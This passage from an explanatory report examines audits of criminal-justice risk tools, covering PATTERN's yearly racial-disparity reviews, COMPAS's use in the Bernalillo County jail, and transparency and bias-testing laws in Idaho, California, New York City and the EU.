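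Not all researchers have followed this advice. Elzayn and Goldin still tested fairness methods on the Broward data in 2026, although their accounting identity holds for any dataset and the records mainly illustrate it. Zilka and colleagues did follow the advice in 2023, examining measurement error as part of their Texas study. The Georgia parole data from the National Institute of Justice's contest are another large test set, but they also use rearrest as the outcome, so they don't solve the label problem.

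### A yearly audit of the federal prison score

The clearest example of an official audit by race is that of PATTERN, the US Justice Department's risk score for federal prisoners. The First Step Act of 2018 required the department to build the tool, check it every year and reduce any disparities as far as possible. Prisoners with eligible offences earn 10 days of credit towards early transfer or release for every 30 days in approved programmes, or 15 days if they stay at minimum or low risk over two assessments.

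The fourth yearly check is the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). Two consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, calculated scores for 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019 and checked who was arrested again or returned to federal prison within three years. PATTERN has separate formulas for men and women, and for general and violent recidivism. These are the results for men on the general score, where "higher risk" means medium or high:

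| Men | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, as the review defines it | 43% | 50% | 42% | 28% | 72% |
| Rated higher risk at last assessment | 38% | 59% | 39% | 26% | 65% |
| Positive predictive value | 72% | 66% | 66% | 67% | 83% |
| False positive rate | 19% | 41% | 23% | 12% | 41% |
| False negative rate | 37% | 23% | 39% | 37% | 25% |
| Difference from white men with the same score, in percentage points | – | −6.6 | −4.3 | −9.3 | +12.5 |

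The last row shows the results of the test that Flores and colleagues applied to COMPAS. A negative number means that men in that group reoffended less often than white men with the same score, so the score overstated their risk relative to white men's. The general COMPAS score in Broward came close to passing this test for Black and white defendants, but PATTERN fails it. PATTERN also fails ProPublica's test, because its false positive rate is more than twice as high for Black men as for white men.

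The review cites Chouldechova's paper, a direct link to the COMPAS dispute, when it explains that no tool can satisfy every definition of fairness. But that result doesn't explain most of the racial gap in PATTERN's false positive rates, which comes from the tool's other errors. If the higher-risk label had the same predictive value and the same false negative rate for both groups, Chouldechova's identity implies that the difference in base rates would make the false positive rate about 1.3 times as high for Black men as for white men. The actual ratio is about 2.2. In Broward, where the base rates were further apart, the corresponding figures were 1.6 and 1.9.

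The violent score errs in the opposite direction for Black men, who were 4.9 points more likely than white men with the same score to have a new violent arrest. Flores and colleagues' data show the same contrast between the general and violent COMPAS scores. In both cases, the contrast is consistent with evidence that arrests exaggerate racial differences less for violence than for drug offences.

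Twenty-seven percent of Black women reoffended, compared with 34 percent of white women, yet PATTERN's general score rated a slightly larger share of Black women higher risk (21.0 percent, against 19.6 percent of white women). (The review's text gives 11.0 and 5.4 percent, but its table shows that those figures are for the violent score.) Black women's reoffending rate was 7.9 points below that of white women with the same score. The gap had grown from 6.9 points among people released a year earlier.

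In 2022 the Justice Department reduced the racial differences in who was rated higher risk by moving the boundaries between risk levels. The Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 to find out whether reconviction could replace rearrest as the outcome being predicted. Greg Ridgeway, who had defended COMPAS's role in assessing needs, joined the review team as a statistical consultant that year.

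*Federal Prisons* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the biases had persisted. Officials could not yet say whether they would be able to use reconviction data. As of January 2026, the latest review was from August 2024, although the law requires one every year. The next review should be more informative, because it will include the first people whom prison staff scored with PATTERN before release. Publishing results by race has let outsiders see the problem worsen for Black prisoners, but it has not fixed it.

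### Laws on openness and testing

The arguments over secrecy contributed to a law in Idaho. In Law360's *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency*, the sponsor of the state's bill credits suggestions from Rebecca Wexler, the legal scholar who had told Glenn Rodríguez's story. The original bill, the Idaho Legislature's *Idaho 2019 H0118 Introduced* (2019), would mainly have required public bodies to show that a pretrial tool was free of bias before using it, and developers to open their records to inspection.

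The first demand was impractical without a definition of bias, since an agency could have picked whichever test its tool passed. The enacted section covers only transparency. Under the Idaho Code, the documents and data that a developer uses to build or validate a pretrial tool must be open to public inspection and testing. If a court considers the score, a party to the case may review "all calculations and data" behind the defendant's result. Under the text on FindLaw, no developer or user may invoke a trade secret to withhold the development records in a criminal or civil case.

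The House approved the measure unanimously, according to MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*. *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019), a notice from the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), calls Idaho the first state to pass such a law. The law took effect on 1 July 2019 and covers only pretrial tools, so it would not have helped Rodríguez or Eric Loomis even in Idaho.

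California instead required testing through SB 36, a law signed in October 2019. According to a report that year by the Public Policy Institute of California, reprinted in the updated version of the Ohio Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Pretrial and Risk Assessment Tool List* (2017), pretrial agencies that use risk tools must test them regularly, and the state's Judicial Council must publish a yearly report on outcomes and possible bias. Forty-nine of the 58 counties were using such tools. The institute warned that many counties handle too few cases to test a tool properly on their own, and that many of the tools were built on populations that did not include Latinos or Asian Americans. Hamilton's results for Hispanic defendants in Broward, which rest on small samples, show why both points matter.

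Ohio decided not to require a risk tool in every court because of concerns about bias. Under the rule in force since July 2020, judges may adopt one locally. The commission's account does not mention COMPAS, so it is weak evidence that the dispute in Florida caused the decision.

New York City's law on hiring software, Local Law 144 of 2021, requires a simpler kind of audit. The city began to enforce it in July 2023. An employer who uses software to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor check it within the year before use, and must publish a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its members that the software moves forward, and divides it by the rate for the most selected group. If the software gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The groups are defined by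 sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio.

If a low-risk label in Broward counted as selection, black defendants would be selected at 0.63 times the rate of white defendants, a ratio that AI Fairness 360 calls disparate impact. The ratio doesn't use outcomes, so it can't distinguish a biased tool from one that reflects a real difference between groups, and it can't detect false positives. Employers would have trouble supplying outcomes anyway, because they never learn how the people they rejected would have performed. The approach predates COMPAS, since federal guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign of discrimination.

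The European Union's AI Act has, since 2 February 2025, banned systems that assess the risk of someone committing a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to criminal activity. If a European police or probation service used a tool like COMPAS, which considers a person's criminal record and leaves the decision to an official, the tool would probably be classed as "high-risk" rather than banned.

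The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, document how the system works and allow for human oversight. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. Neither the European nor the New York law mentions COMPAS, and their dates alone don't show that the dispute shaped them.

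### A COMPAS audit from 2026

Severson of the University of New Mexico checked COMPAS for the Bernalillo County jail in January 2026, to help a federal monitor who oversees how the jail classifies people. The posted copy is headed "DRAFT: DO NOT CIRCULATE", so its figures may change. Severson's study is more independent than a 2020 study by Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, who also answered Rudin and colleagues on Northpointe's behalf.

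Severson studied 40,170 bookings of 18,916 people between April 2021 and December 2024 at a jail where staff use COMPAS to assign people to minimum, medium or maximum security. The outcome measured was any recorded breach of jail rules before release, including accusations that staff later dismissed.

| Security level | Bookings | With a recorded breach | Average stay | Breaches per 1,000 people per 30 days |
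|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 16,356 | 9.9% | 22 days | 235 |
| Medium | 21,902 | 16.6% | 39 days | 240 |
| Maximum | 1,912 | 26.6% | 63 days | 276 |

Severson concludes that the steady rise in rule-breaking from lower to higher security levels supports continued use of COMPAS. But much of that rise occurs because people at higher levels stay longer and have more time to break a rule. Per day in custody, the rate at medium security is only 2 percent higher than at minimum, and the rate at maximum is 17 percent higher. The AUC was 0.585, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, although Severson rightly notes that using only three levels lowers it. The draft's outcome data are also inconsistent, with 2,155 dismissed accusations in the text and 9,236 in a table.

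Among bookings with no recorded breach, 57 percent were at medium or maximum security. An auditor following ProPublica would next check whether that share differs by race. Ten years after *Machine Bias*, Severson's university audit of the same company's product for a public jail breaks its results down only by sex and age, not by race.

The results by age and sex show why the choice of measure matters. Severson found similar AUCs for men and women (0.588 and 0.581) and for three age groups (0.587 to 0.613), and concluded that COMPAS works comparably for all of them. But the same security level corresponds to different breach rates in different groups, so the levels do not work comparably by Northpointe's own standard. At minimum security, people under 25 had an expected rate of 442 breaches, compared with 150 for people over 39. At medium security, the rate was 284 for women and 230 for men.

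Severson judged reliability by how often staff overrode classifications (4.8 percent) and how often they completed them within a day of booking (98.9 percent). These figures show that staff used the tool promptly and seldom departed from it, but they do not measure agreement between officers. An officer who never questions the software's result will have a low override rate whether the answers are right or wrong.

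### What audits still leave out

Severson did not check the answers on the forms against other records, and neither did ProPublica, which checked only its own matching of names. Much can go wrong before a score reaches an auditor, as happened with PATTERN, the Justice Department's risk tool for federal prisoners. The department rushed the first version to meet a deadline from Congress. In January 2021 it reported that an independent review of the data and code had found errors in how the developers scored and coded some items. The rebuilt version took effect in spring 2022. Even after earlier corrections, about 14,000 prisoners were in the wrong risk category, according to WUNC's *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners* (2022). Comparing the finished scores by race could not have identified those people.

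Some of the records behind PATTERN are still unreliable. GAO found mistakes in the data on who had taken part in prison programmes, which officials attributed to data-entry errors. A man who completes eleven or more programmes has 12 points taken off his general score, and the medium band is only 15 points wide. If the records of completed programmes contain similar mistakes, they could change a prisoner's risk level and so the credits he earns.

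Unlike a COMPAS score, a PATTERN score is something a prisoner can work out for himself, because the Justice Department publishes the points. Take a man of 35 with six criminal history points, a high school diploma, an untreated drug problem, and no violence, escapes or breaches of prison rules on his record. For general recidivism he gets 21 points for his age and 16 for his criminal history, less 2 for the diploma:

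$$21 + 16 - 2 = 35$$

Scores from 6 to 39 are low risk. If a clerk enters seven criminal history points instead of six, that item is worth 24 and his total is 43, which is medium risk. He can see the mistake, show how it changed his score and work out that finishing residential drug treatment would take off 4 points and make him low risk again. Rodríguez had to collect other prisoners' results to learn much less than this. To check a score, a person needs the entries as well as the published formula, and Idaho's law provides for both in pretrial cases. The European Act will entitle people to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision, but will not give them a right to recalculate the score.

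Auditors also rarely ask whether a tool needs all its questions. PATTERN's four formulas use 12 to 14 items each, mostly from prison records, and their AUCs in the 2024 review ranged from 0.745 to 0.776 at the last assessment. Studies of COMPAS in Broward typically found AUCs of about 0.70. The populations and outcomes differ, so this comparison doesn't prove that the shorter tool is better, but it doesn't support the idea that a long interview is necessary.

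Severson had the data for a more direct test, in which an auditor could have compared COMPAS with a rule based on age and length of stay to see whether the rest of the form added anything. Per day in custody, age seems to predict rule-breaking better than the security level does, since the youngest people at minimum security broke rules at three times the rate of the oldest. Half of the bookings in the study ended within a week. At Northpointe's estimate of ten minutes to an hour per assessment, 40,170 full interviews would take between about 6,700 and 40,000 hours of staff time.
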